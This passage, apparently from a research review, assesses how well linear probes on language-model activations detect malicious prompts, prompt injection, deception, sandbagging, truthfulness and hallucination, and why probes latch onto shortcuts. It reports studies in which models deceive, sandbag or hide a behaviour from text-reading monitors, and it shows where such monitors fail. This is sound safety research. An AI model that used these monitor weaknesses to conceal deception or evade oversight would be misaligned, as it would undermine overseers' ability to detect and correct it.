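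They then trained probes on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, together with one of two malicious sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested the probes on another harmless dataset, Dolly, and two other malicious ones, HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives the percentage of prompts in each test dataset that the probes classified correctly.

| Model | BeaverTailsEval: Dolly | BeaverTailsEval: HarmBench | BeaverTailsEval: AdvBench | ForbiddenQuestions: Dolly | ForbiddenQuestions: HarmBench | ForbiddenQuestions: AdvBench |
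|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 84.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 | 90.6 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.4 | 10.5 | 12.1 | 95.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 | 89.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 | 94.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

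No probe caught even half of the malicious prompts in either set. These accuracies are at a fixed threshold, but lowering it may not fix the problem, because in 9 of the 14 cases the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of HarmBench. The Gemma-3-27B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. One possible reason is that it learned to tell questions from instructions, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions.

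To check for such cues, Wang and colleagues first trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases. Its accuracy on test prompts from the training datasets ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. A classifier can therefore score high on those datasets without understanding harm, though this doesn't show that the probes used the same words.

In the next experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in malicious prompts but kept the sentence form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Every rewrite was meant to be harmless, but probes trained on the original prompts still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewrites as malicious, across three models, four malicious datasets and two benign ones.

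Finally, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites, and most of the false alarms disappeared. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that probes flagged after training with Alpaca as the benign set.

| Model | AdvBench, rewritten | AdvBench, also paraphrased | HarmBench, rewritten | HarmBench, also paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.6 | 17.3 | 75.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4 | 4.0 | 79.0 | 2.0 |
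| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6 | 0.2 | 63.5 | 0.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes depend on the phrasing of instructions. The false alarms on the harmless rewrites are good evidence for this, since the rewrites keep little of the originals except their form. The recovery in accuracy after paraphrasing is weaker evidence, because the transfer results show that these probes often classify unfamiliar malicious prompts as benign. The probes might therefore have classified any paraphrase as benign. Paraphrasing the malicious prompts in the same way would have tested this, but Wang and colleagues paraphrased only the harmless ones.

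The probes also used alarming words as a cue. On harmless prompts from the XSTest test set, such as "How to kill a Python process", they had false positive rates of 40% to 80%. The results did not depend much on the kind of classifier. With Gemma-3-4B, logistic regression and a small neural network also had 99.0% accuracy on the original data but about 23% to 30% on the rewrites.

The experiments show less clearly what the language models themselves represent. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether each prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on two malicious and two benign datasets. They infer that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. However, they asked about the original prompts, not the rewrites or XSTest, so the models could have relied on some of the same cues as the probes. They also plotted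 the activations in two dimensions and found that the malicious prompts and their harmless rewrites clustered together. Such a plot shows only the directions in which the activations vary most, so harmfulness might still be readable from another direction.

A probe that transfers better may still rely on a cue other than harmfulness. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction to classify the prompt, then read the activation. This helped probes rank prompts from unfamiliar datasets on two of three models. The instruction worked about as well when the class names were "A" and "B" as when they were "malicious" and "benign". They don't claim that the improved probe detects actual harm.

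### Adding the missing negatives

If a probe uses a shortcut because it works on every training example, the obvious remedy is to add examples where it fails. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tried this on probes for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or file that an AI agent will read. The usual test measures how well a probe distinguishes moments when the agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same attacked conversations. Injections come at predictable points and make the text longer, so a logistic regression on seven measures of position and length, with no access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

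Kale and Vishwanath made two kinds of harmless comparison for each attack. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" keeps the same formatted block but replaces the attacker's request with a harmless notice. Across six models, a probe trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes.

They then added such examples to the training set. The next table compares versions of one logistic regression classifier, trained on the same layer of each model and tested in applications that were included in its training data.

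| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% |
| Standard and twins | 22% | 89% |
| Standard and look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Standard, twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% |

Twins mainly removed the position shortcut, and look-alikes mainly removed the formatting one. A team can therefore remove one shortcut and leave another almost intact. For example, adding harmless posts that contain swearing would not stop the forum's probe from relying on post length.

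This experiment partly answers the question that Wang and colleagues left open, at least for injections. The classifier and the activations stayed the same, so the activations must have contained information about the injected request that the classifier did not learn to use from the standard training data. Some of that information may still have been a shortcut, because the benchmark reuses one attacker account in each application, such as a single bank account number, and a probe could learn to recognise it. In applications that shared no such details with the training set, the improved probe still ranked attacks above their clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.92.

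### Labels that coincide in training

Matched examples are only possible if the cue and the concept can vary separately. They never did in the data that Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) used for *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which represented deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, and trained a probe to identify the type of reasoning from Qwen3-14B's activations. At layer 32 it was right every time. A probe for the source of the question was necessarily right every time too, because each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark.

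Sahoo and colleagues then used a regression to remove the part of the activations that could be predicted from the question's source, number of answer options and response length. The probe's accuracy dropped to 33.5%, which is chance, and they concluded that the separation came entirely from format. That conclusion is too strong because source and reasoning type are the same label here, so removing everything that source predicts also removes everything that reasoning type predicts. The three groups then have nearly the same average activation, which leaves a linear probe with almost nothing to learn. This would happen even if the model represented deduction well. The experiment shows that the original 100% accuracy was not evidence of reasoning types, but it can't show that the model lacks them.

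Jayabahu calls it perfect aliasing when two candidate labels agree on every training example, so that no way of fitting the probe can distinguish them. In the game with allies and rivals, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same on ally trials. This is how the probe trained only on ally trials could score 0.006 for the bit on rival trials, while a probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000.

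The ally-trained probe gives the same score $s$ whichever label it was trained on, and on rival trials the two labels swap the positive and negative examples. Its AUROCs for them therefore add up to one. With $t$ for the secret bit, the AUROC for the bit is

$$A_t = P\big(s(x_{t=1}) > s(x_{t=0})\big)$$

and the AUROC for the prescribed answer is

$$A_a = P\big(s(x_{t=0}) > s(x_{t=1})\big) = 1 - A_t$$

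Ties count as one half in each AUROC, so they don't change the sum. The proof doesn't depend on the model, so we can't tell from the low score whether the model still represents what is true.

The probe trained on both kinds of trial shows that the bit could still be read from the model's internal features. That probe also had about twice as many training examples. More ally trials could not have separated the two labels, because the labels agree on every ally trial, but the extra examples may have helped in other ways. Training on both kinds of trial also requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have if nobody has yet caught the model deceiving anyone.

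A further experiment tested whether the probe was just reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. The model had to work out the bit from two quantities and a rule for comparing them. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both kinds of trial did no better than chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could read it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading something the model had computed. However, this model was following an instruction to deceive, and in a repeat of the test it gave rivals a false answer only about 55% of the time. Jayabahu tried and failed three times to train a model by reinforcement learning to deceive only rivals in this version of the game.

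A probe may be able to read the bit even if the model does not use it. Jayabahu added the successful probe's direction to the activations of the Gemma model that had learned to deceive every rival. At the strengths tested, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

Retraining a probe for each new condition can also make a model seem to change more than it does. The two Llama-3.1-8B probes that disagreed about the same rival trials came from a larger comparison of 14 instructions to deceive. When Jayabahu trained a new probe for each instruction, the AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had inverted the model's representation of truth. A single probe, trained on another version and kept fixed, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14, so much of the variation came from retraining the probe.

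### Removing the text that reveals the answer

A probe for deception or bias might also respond to text that openly mentions the behaviour. If the system prompt tells a model to underperform on a test, a probe can detect the instruction without detecting anything about how the model carries it out. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 study, tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Developers routinely filter text this way when they evaluate monitors that read a model's output.

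The study also trained models that show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the probes had an AUROC of 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered test, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. The sandbagging probe was therefore almost useless where a developer would need it most, since a developer who can read about the behaviour in the text has little need for a probe.

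Both comparisons change more than the textual evidence. A filter may remove useful information along with the telltale words, and a model trained to hide a behaviour may produce it through a different internal mechanism from a model that follows an instruction. With an AUROC of 0.51, these probes found no usable signal in the specially trained models, but the activations may still contain one, and a probe trained on examples from such models might do better.

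### Rules that ignore the activations

When researchers can't remove a cue, they can measure how well a classifier would do using only that cue. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, did this for probes that look for the step where a model's reasoning on a maths problem goes wrong. To find that step, they had the model continue its reasoning many times from different points and looked for the first step after which it almost never reached the right answer. These steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for a 4-billion-parameter model and 75% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

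The competing rule uses only length, picking the step at a fixed fraction of the way through, with the fraction chosen on other problems. On 2,289 failed attempts by the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. The probe did not beat the rule in any of 10 training runs. On the larger model, a different probe scored 42.9% or 40.5%, depending on its inputs, compared with 50.3% for the rule. Without the rule for comparison, the first probe's 46.3% would have looked quite good.

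The activations may still contain information about where the reasoning failed. Under one of two training settings, averaging five of the probes beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points (confidence interval 0.2 to 5.0), so those probes seem to have used something besides length. The labels were also noisy, because Subhnil and colleagues sampled only 4 to 16 continuations from each point they checked, and they suspect the noise hid some of what the probes had learned. In about half of the attempts, the activation meant to represent the final step came from an earlier one.

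A simple baseline also came close to a probe on an easier task, predicting whether the final answer would be correct. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on both models, while a classifier using eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model checked its own work, had 0.78 and 0.77. The difference was statistically reliable but smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had required in advance. When they removed the influence of five simple variables from the probe's score, its AUROC was still above 0.72, so these variables explain only part of its performance.

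Some probes do better when simple cues are misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a user's query requires, using 220 queries written with misleading surface cues. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B identified the targeted requirement in 79.1% of them. Three text-only classifiers, based on word counts, short phrases or sentence embeddings, did so in about 62%. When all three kinds of requirement had to be right, the probes succeeded on 60.5% of the queries and the text-only classifiers on 36% to 39%. The probes must therefore have used information that these classifiers missed, although the probes could still depend on subtler cues that the queries did not test.

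## Tests of probes on datasets they were not trained on

A test can miss a shortcut if the test text shares it with the training text, so researchers also test probes on datasets from other sources. Wang and colleagues' malicious-prompt probes did badly on such a test, but other probes have done far better. Deception probes alone have scored from 0.157 to 0.999 AUROC on datasets they were not trained on.

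### Truth probes and the word "not"

The debate over whether probes transfer to new datasets began with probes for truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained small neural networks on activations for true and false statements about topics such as animals, companies and inventions, and tested each network on a topic it had not seen. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer, on scientific facts, a topic missing from their training data. They then negated some of the same statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing.

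To do worse than guessing, a probe has to track something that negation reverses. *The Geometry of Truth* suggests one candidate, which is how closely the things in a statement are associated. Paris and France are closely associated, so association goes with truth in "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in "Paris is not in France". Suppose truth adds a vector $t$ to the activation and close association adds an orthogonal vector $a$. The difference of class means is then $t+a$ for ordinary statements and $t-a$ for negated ones. If a share $q$ of the training statements are negated, and half of each kind are true, the probe is

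$$\theta = t + (1-2q)\,a$$

and the average gap between its scores for true and false negated statements is

$$\theta^\top(t-a) = \|t\|^2 - (1-2q)\|a\|^2.$$

If the training set has no negated statements, the gap is negative whenever $a$ is longer than $t$, and the probe ranks most negated statements the wrong way round. If it has equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements, association cancels out. A probe trained only on ordinary statements can therefore fail on negated ones even when the model has a good direction for truth.

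Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%, which they took as a sign that the probes had never detected truth. But they added only 550 negated statements to about 16,000 ordinary ones, so $q$ was about 0.03 and the factor $1-2q$ was still 0.93. The formula is only a rough guide because their probes were not linear, but the addition was probably too small to show whether the probes had detected truth.

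Marks and Tegmark found that linear probes transferred better to new datasets when trained on statements together with their opposites. On LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for the two kinds of number comparison, while in the larger model they separated along the same direction. In *Truth is universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) later built a classifier meant to handle negation. It was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies.

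A 2024 survey, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, one for each combination of 18 datasets, eight fitting methods and ten layers, and tested every probe on every dataset. It measured recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes had a recovered accuracy above 80%, and the best one reached 92.8%.

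Those figures are less impressive than they look, because guessing also recovers much of the best probe's accuracy. If the best probe for a yes/no dataset is 90% accurate, a coin toss recovers 56% of that accuracy, and a probe that recovers 80% is right only 72% of the time. The author also chose the best probe by its validation scores on the other datasets, so the choice depended on those datasets' labels.

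The survey's results for linear discriminant analysis, which whitens the activations, qualify the theory of whitening. It beat the plain difference of means on familiar datasets but transferred worse than any other method. It relies on the covariance of the training activations, which may differ in another dataset.

### High-stakes conversations and deception

The best-documented success is a probe that detects high-stakes conversations, in which a language model's output could lead to serious harm. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write training messages in varied tones, lengths and languages. They dropped borderline examples and used a word-count classifier to remove messages in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label. They trained the probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them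 on six outside datasets with about 6,500 examples, including chatbot conversations, medical notes and attempts to provoke harmful answers. Five contain text from people, and the sixth is synthetic. The mean AUROC was above 0.91.

This is strong evidence of transfer to new text, but the test was easier than real traffic in one respect, because McKenzie and colleagues removed the borderline cases from the test sets too. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model they prompted or fine-tuned for the task caught 55%. The filtering also failed to remove some shortcuts. The probe flagged a question about leaving through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

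GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the score can't reveal a labelling bias. People who checked a sample of the labels mostly agreed with them, but McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes".

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B using contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. They tested it on more realistic situations, such as a model sandbagging or concealing insider trading. Its scores were even higher, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999.

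A 2026 replication recalculated those scores from the released data and got the same values, then tested five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It trained each probe on one of three datasets (role-playing dialogues, insider-trading reports or sandbagging answers) and tested it on the other two. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but 0.468 over the 30 tests on other datasets. Probes trained on role-playing ranked sandbagging answers backwards in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The other 25 tests averaged 0.52, so reversed rankings do not explain most of the failure.

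The two sets of results are compatible. The replication used smaller models and narrower training data, and the small models only processed answers generated by the 70-billion-parameter model, rather than generating deceptive answers of their own. The data format also changed from free dialogue in the role-playing dataset to multiple choice in the sandbagging dataset. Within the sandbagging data, a probe was nearly perfect even on a 1-billion-parameter model, so it probably relied on a shortcut.

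### Hallucination detectors

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, traced a probe's poor performance on new data to a particular shortcut. They trained a logistic regression probe on LLaMA-2-7B's activations for RAGTruth, a dataset of model-written texts that annotators had checked against the source material. Its AUROC was 0.795 on RAGTruth but 0.514 on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. A probe on SAE features scored 0.485 on SQuAD.

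RAGTruth mixes three tasks with different hallucination rates. For LLaMA-2-7B, annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the texts written from structured data, 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries. A rule that flags every text written from structured data, and nothing else, has an AUROC of 0.712. A linear probe can apply this rule because it can identify those prompts perfectly from the activations. Within any single task, logistic regression scored only 0.64 to 0.69. Much of the 0.795 therefore came from telling the tasks apart, which doesn't help on SQuAD. For the SQuAD test, Dubanowska and colleagues also used the layer that had scored best on the three tasks combined, which may just be the layer where the task is easiest to recognise.

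Earlier work concluded that hallucination detectors could not transfer to datasets they were not trained on. Newer detectors do transfer, but mainly to closely related text. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), the probes read the activations of an "observer", a language model that reads another model's answer. *ActMap* (2026) describes a detector that uses maps of a model's activations as the model writes.

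| Detector | Training data | New data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues | RAGTruth | SQuAD | 0.514 |
| *Grounding Probes* | RAGTruth | HaluEval, questions | 0.837–0.943 |
| *Grounding Probes* | RAGTruth | HaluEval, dialogue | 0.682–0.804 |
| *Grounding Probes* | RAGTruth | HaluEval, summaries | 0.643–0.704 |
| *ActMap* | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | NQ-Open (general knowledge) | 0.837 |
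| *ActMap* | TriviaQA and NQ-Open | GSM8K (maths problems) | 0.617 |
| *ActMap* | Two language models | A third language model | 0.510 |

Surprisingly, the probes scored 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval's summaries than on RAGTruth's, so training on summaries from one dataset does not ensure equal performance on summaries from another. On questions, three of the four observers scored higher on HaluEval than on RAGTruth. HaluEval's questions are probably easier, so the higher scores are weak evidence of how much of the probes' skill carried over.

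The last row matters to anyone who replaces a language model, because a detector trained on two models performed close to chance on a third. The reason may be that each model has its own internal coordinates.

A similar pattern appears in probes for questions that a model cannot answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) compares datasets in which questions are labelled "unanswerable" for different reasons. Probes transferred between two sets of maths problems with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97, and between two sets of questions about a supplied text with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90. But a probe trained on questions to which nobody knows the answer scored about 0.995 on its own dataset and only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the maths sets.

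The same study shows that the choice of layer can make a probe appear to transfer better than it does. Under a decision rule fixed in advance, four of six models failed to transfer across the datasets as a whole. When the layer was chosen using only the training dataset, all six failed.

Some detectors transfer better because they discard most of the activation, leaving the probe fewer possible shortcuts to learn. *TriLens* (2026) measures how uncertain a model's next-word prediction would be if the model stopped at each layer, and trains a probe on those uncertainties. Across 12 pairs of different datasets, its mean AUROC was 0.848, compared with 0.678 for the kind of probe that Azaria and Mitchell introduced. It also did better on familiar data, but its AUROC fell less on new data (by 0.059, compared with 0.100). *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports that raw activations do best on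 familiar data but lose much of this advantage on new datasets and tasks.

### Language proficiency across corpora

A change of dataset can also change what the labels mean. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tried to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays. They trained five types of probe on activations from seven models, using 6,049 essays in seven languages from nine corpora. They tested the probes on essays from the same mixture of corpora as the training essays, and separately on a corpus left out of training.

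The measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large errors more than small ones. The probes averaged 0.587 in the first test and 0.379 in the second, a drop of 35%, although the paper gives 37.9%. A baseline that used only the lengths of the essay, its sentences and its words scored 0.446 and 0.336. The probes' lead over this baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so on an unfamiliar corpus the probes did only slightly better with thousands of activation values than the baseline did with three measures of length.

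Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes learned properties of each corpus, such as topic and language. That is likely, since exam boards set different topics at different levels. But some of the drop may come from the labels. In two corpora, the label is the average of three raters' scores. In a third, 37 judges ranked pairs of essays and the researchers converted the rankings into levels. In a fourth, the label is the level of the course the student was taking. Two students who write equally well could have different labels, so even a probe that measured proficiency perfectly would lose points.

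The corpora also cover different ranges of levels. All but 31 of the 806 Italian essays are at two neighbouring levels, which leaves little variation for any predictor to explain. The baseline's score also fell by a quarter, which suggests that the left-out corpora were harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the probes. Training and testing a probe within each corpus would show how much of the loss remains.

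### How far one kind of text covers another

The high-stakes probe may have transferred so well partly because of the concept it detects. Checkervarty compared three concepts using the same type of probe and the same data generators, and divided each concept into four to six kinds of conversation. For instruction following, these include needless refusals and replies that contradict a supplied document.

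Each kind was about equally easy to learn from its own examples. Checkervarty fitted a curve to AUROC as the training set grew and found the number of examples at which the probe had made half of its eventual gain. Across the three concepts, the median was 7 to 11 generated examples per kind, or 9 to 17 real ones, and a finished probe would need more.

How well probes trained on one kind of example worked on the other kinds varied by concept. The table gives the AUROC of probes trained on one kind and tested on the others. It also gives the share of the gain from the full training set that remained when Checkervarty removed every example of the kind being tested.

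| Concept | AUROC on other kinds, generated text | AUROC on other kinds, real text | Gain without the tested kind, generated text | Gain without the tested kind, real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 | 90% | 76% |
| Instruction following | 0.80 | 0.59 | about 67% | 51% |

For high-stakes situations, a developer who forgets one kind of conversation usually loses little. For instruction following, the same oversight costs about half of the gain on real text. Checkervarty offers a rough rule for how much more data a mixed training set needs than a set of the right kind alone. With $K$ kinds and an average AUROC of $T$ between them, the multiplier is

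$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T).$$

The value given by the rule is 1 if the kinds substitute for one another perfectly and $K$ if transfer between them is no better than chance. For instruction following on real text, where $K = 6$ and $T = 0.59$, the rule gives 5.1, and the measured value was 4.7. For most individual kinds, the rule was within a factor of two of the measured value.

The high-stakes test sets were four of the six that McKenzie and colleagues used, so their probe had the advantage of a concept that is unusually easy to detect in new datasets. With 590 generated training examples, Checkervarty's probes averaged 0.96 to 0.98 on three of the four sets but only 0.82 on the other, which contained records of models calling software tools. Adding a few labelled examples from the new source can help in such cases. McKenzie and colleagues clearly improved their probe with just 32 from the test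 sets' sources.

### A signal that the ordinary probe misses

A probe can also fail on a new dataset even when its training data contain a signal that would transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for such a signal in the deception datasets of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They trained a logistic regression probe on role-playing dialogues, using layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, and tested it on sandbagging and two insider-trading datasets. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.874 on the insider-trading dataset in which the model confirms its story when questioned, but scored lower on the other two datasets.

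They then rewrote the activations in terms of principal components, which are orthogonal directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them, and kept the first 100. Their greedy search for useful components works as follows:

1. Start with no components.
2. Try adding each remaining component in turn, and refit the probe on the role-playing data each time.
3. Keep the component that most improves AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset.
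4. Repeat until no component adds more than 0.001.

The search kept 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the dataset. Although the probe's weights came only from role-playing, it did nearly as well as a probe trained on the new dataset. The table's columns give the AUROC of the ordinary probe, the two ways of selecting components, and a probe trained on the new dataset's labels.

| New dataset | Ordinary probe | Language model selects | Greedy search selects | Trained on new dataset |
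|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

As Yoo and Skapars say, the greedy result is an upper bound, because the search uses labels that a developer would not have for new text. They scored each selection on examples that the search had not used, which guards against fitting individual examples. But the search could improve the probe even if role-playing and sandbagging had nothing in common. The role-playing probe's weights would still have the right sign for sandbagging on about half of the components, and the search could use the sandbagging labels to keep those components and drop the rest. Running the same search from a probe for an unrelated concept would show how much of the improvement comes from this selection.

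The language model's selection avoids the problem, since it used no labels from the new datasets. For each component, the model read the eight role-playing examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how well it should generalise. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that got the highest rating given, a 6, in two separate runs. This closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the greedy search on insider-trading reports:

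$$\frac{0.881-0.706}{0.929-0.706} = 0.78$$

On sandbagging it closed only 25% of the gap. So the role-playing data contained a transferable signal, at least for insider trading, but the ordinary probe had put too much weight on other features. Selecting the components with the largest weights in the role-playing probe gave no improvement, which suggests that the features that probe relied on most were specific to role-playing.

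The 2026 replication used the same model as Yoo and Skapars and also trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging, but its probe had an AUROC of 0.157, while their ordinary probe scored 0.606. Both studies averaged activations over the response and fitted logistic regression. The replication read a layer a little over a quarter of the way through the model, while Yoo and Skapars read one near the middle, which earlier work had picked because it transferred well. The two studies may also have scaled the activations and penalised large weights differently. A badly reversed ranking on one layer is therefore weak evidence about what the whole model represents.

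### Different representations or the wrong direction

When a probe fails on a new dataset, researchers have concluded either that the model represents the concept differently in each domain, so no single probe could work everywhere, or that the model has a shared representation and the probe uses the wrong direction. Training a new probe on the new dataset cannot distinguish these explanations, because it would succeed in both cases.

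Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both views are partly right. They trained a separate probe on Llama-3.3-70B for each of five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe transferred well to the other four kinds, but the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They did no better when the prompt told the model to act as a dishonest person, so that a true statement counted as the lie. A single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe.

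They take this as evidence for a general direction that training on one domain fails to find. But a joint probe can also succeed without any shared representation. If two domains use orthogonal vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$, then the probe $w = u_1 + u_2$ separates the classes in both, since

$$w^\top u_1 = \|u_1\|^2, \qquad w^\top u_2 = \|u_2\|^2.$$

Ying and colleagues consider this possibility themselves, based on an experiment in which they added the directions to a smaller Llama model's activations. Most domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while the general direction slightly reduced it. They also found directions that worked in one domain but performed close to chance in all the others, so at least some of the representation is domain-specific.

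Their measure of similarity between probes seems at first to explain transfer almost completely. For two probes $w_A$ and $w_B$, and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations, it is

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of domains, while the ordinary cosine between the probes accounted for 56%. However, the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the test domain's own probe is nearly always right, any probe whose scores correlate with its scores must do well too. Computing the measure also requires a probe trained on the new domain, so a developer with no labels from that domain can't use it to predict failure. The result does show that two probes with a cosine near zero can still agree on real text, which weakens earlier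 arguments that nearly orthogonal probes must detect different things.

The best evidence that the representations themselves differ comes from comparing models before and after they are trained as chat assistants. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The further training apparently made the models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods.

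A more direct test is to train a probe on many domains and then try it on one it has never seen. According to Ying and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that truth probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new ones, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly across tasks. Checkervarty ran the same kind of test on other concepts, leaving the kind of example being tested out of the training data. For high-stakes situations, the direction the probes learned also worked on the omitted kind. For instruction following, much of the gain required training on examples of the tested kind, as one would expect if the model represents needless refusals differently from contradicted documents.

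The wrong-direction reading therefore fits truth and high-stakes situations fairly well, and more varied training data is a sensible remedy there. The different-representation reading fits better where a label groups together several loosely related failures, as "instruction following" and "unanswerable" do. For those labels, varied examples of other kinds are a poor substitute for examples of the missing kind. Disrespect on a forum could fit either reading, since insults, sarcasm and talking down to newcomers may share a direction in the activations or have little in common. The team can only settle this with its 200 posts if they include enough of each kind to train a probe on one and test it on another.

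## Comparisons of sparse autoencoder features with raw activations

Yoo and Skapars improved a deception probe by restricting it to a few principal components. An SAE probe also uses few inputs, but each is a feature that ideally represents a single concept, and the SAE learned its features without the probe's labels. In most comparisons, SAE probes have not copied fewer label errors than probes on raw activations or worked better on new text, though these differences gave reason to expect both. SAE features do make some faults in a dataset easier to find.

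### Why a few features might help

An SAE probe with 16 features has too few weights to memorise every wrong label among the forum team's 120 training posts. If one feature is active on insults of every kind, a probe that relies on it should catch insults that never appeared in the 200 posts, perhaps even in other languages. A person can also look at the texts that activate each of the 16 features and delete any feature unrelated to disrespect.

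The protection against wrong labels depends on using few features. Write $d_i$ for the decoder's vector for feature $i$. The score that a raw-activation probe $w$ gives a post is then

$$w^\top x = \sum_i (w^\top d_i)\, f_i(x) + w^\top b_{\text{dec}} + w^\top (x-\hat{x}).$$

A probe that used every feature could give feature $i$ the weight $w^\top d_i$ and use the second term as its offset. Its scores would then match the raw probe's, including their biases, except for the last term, which comes from the SAE's reconstruction error.

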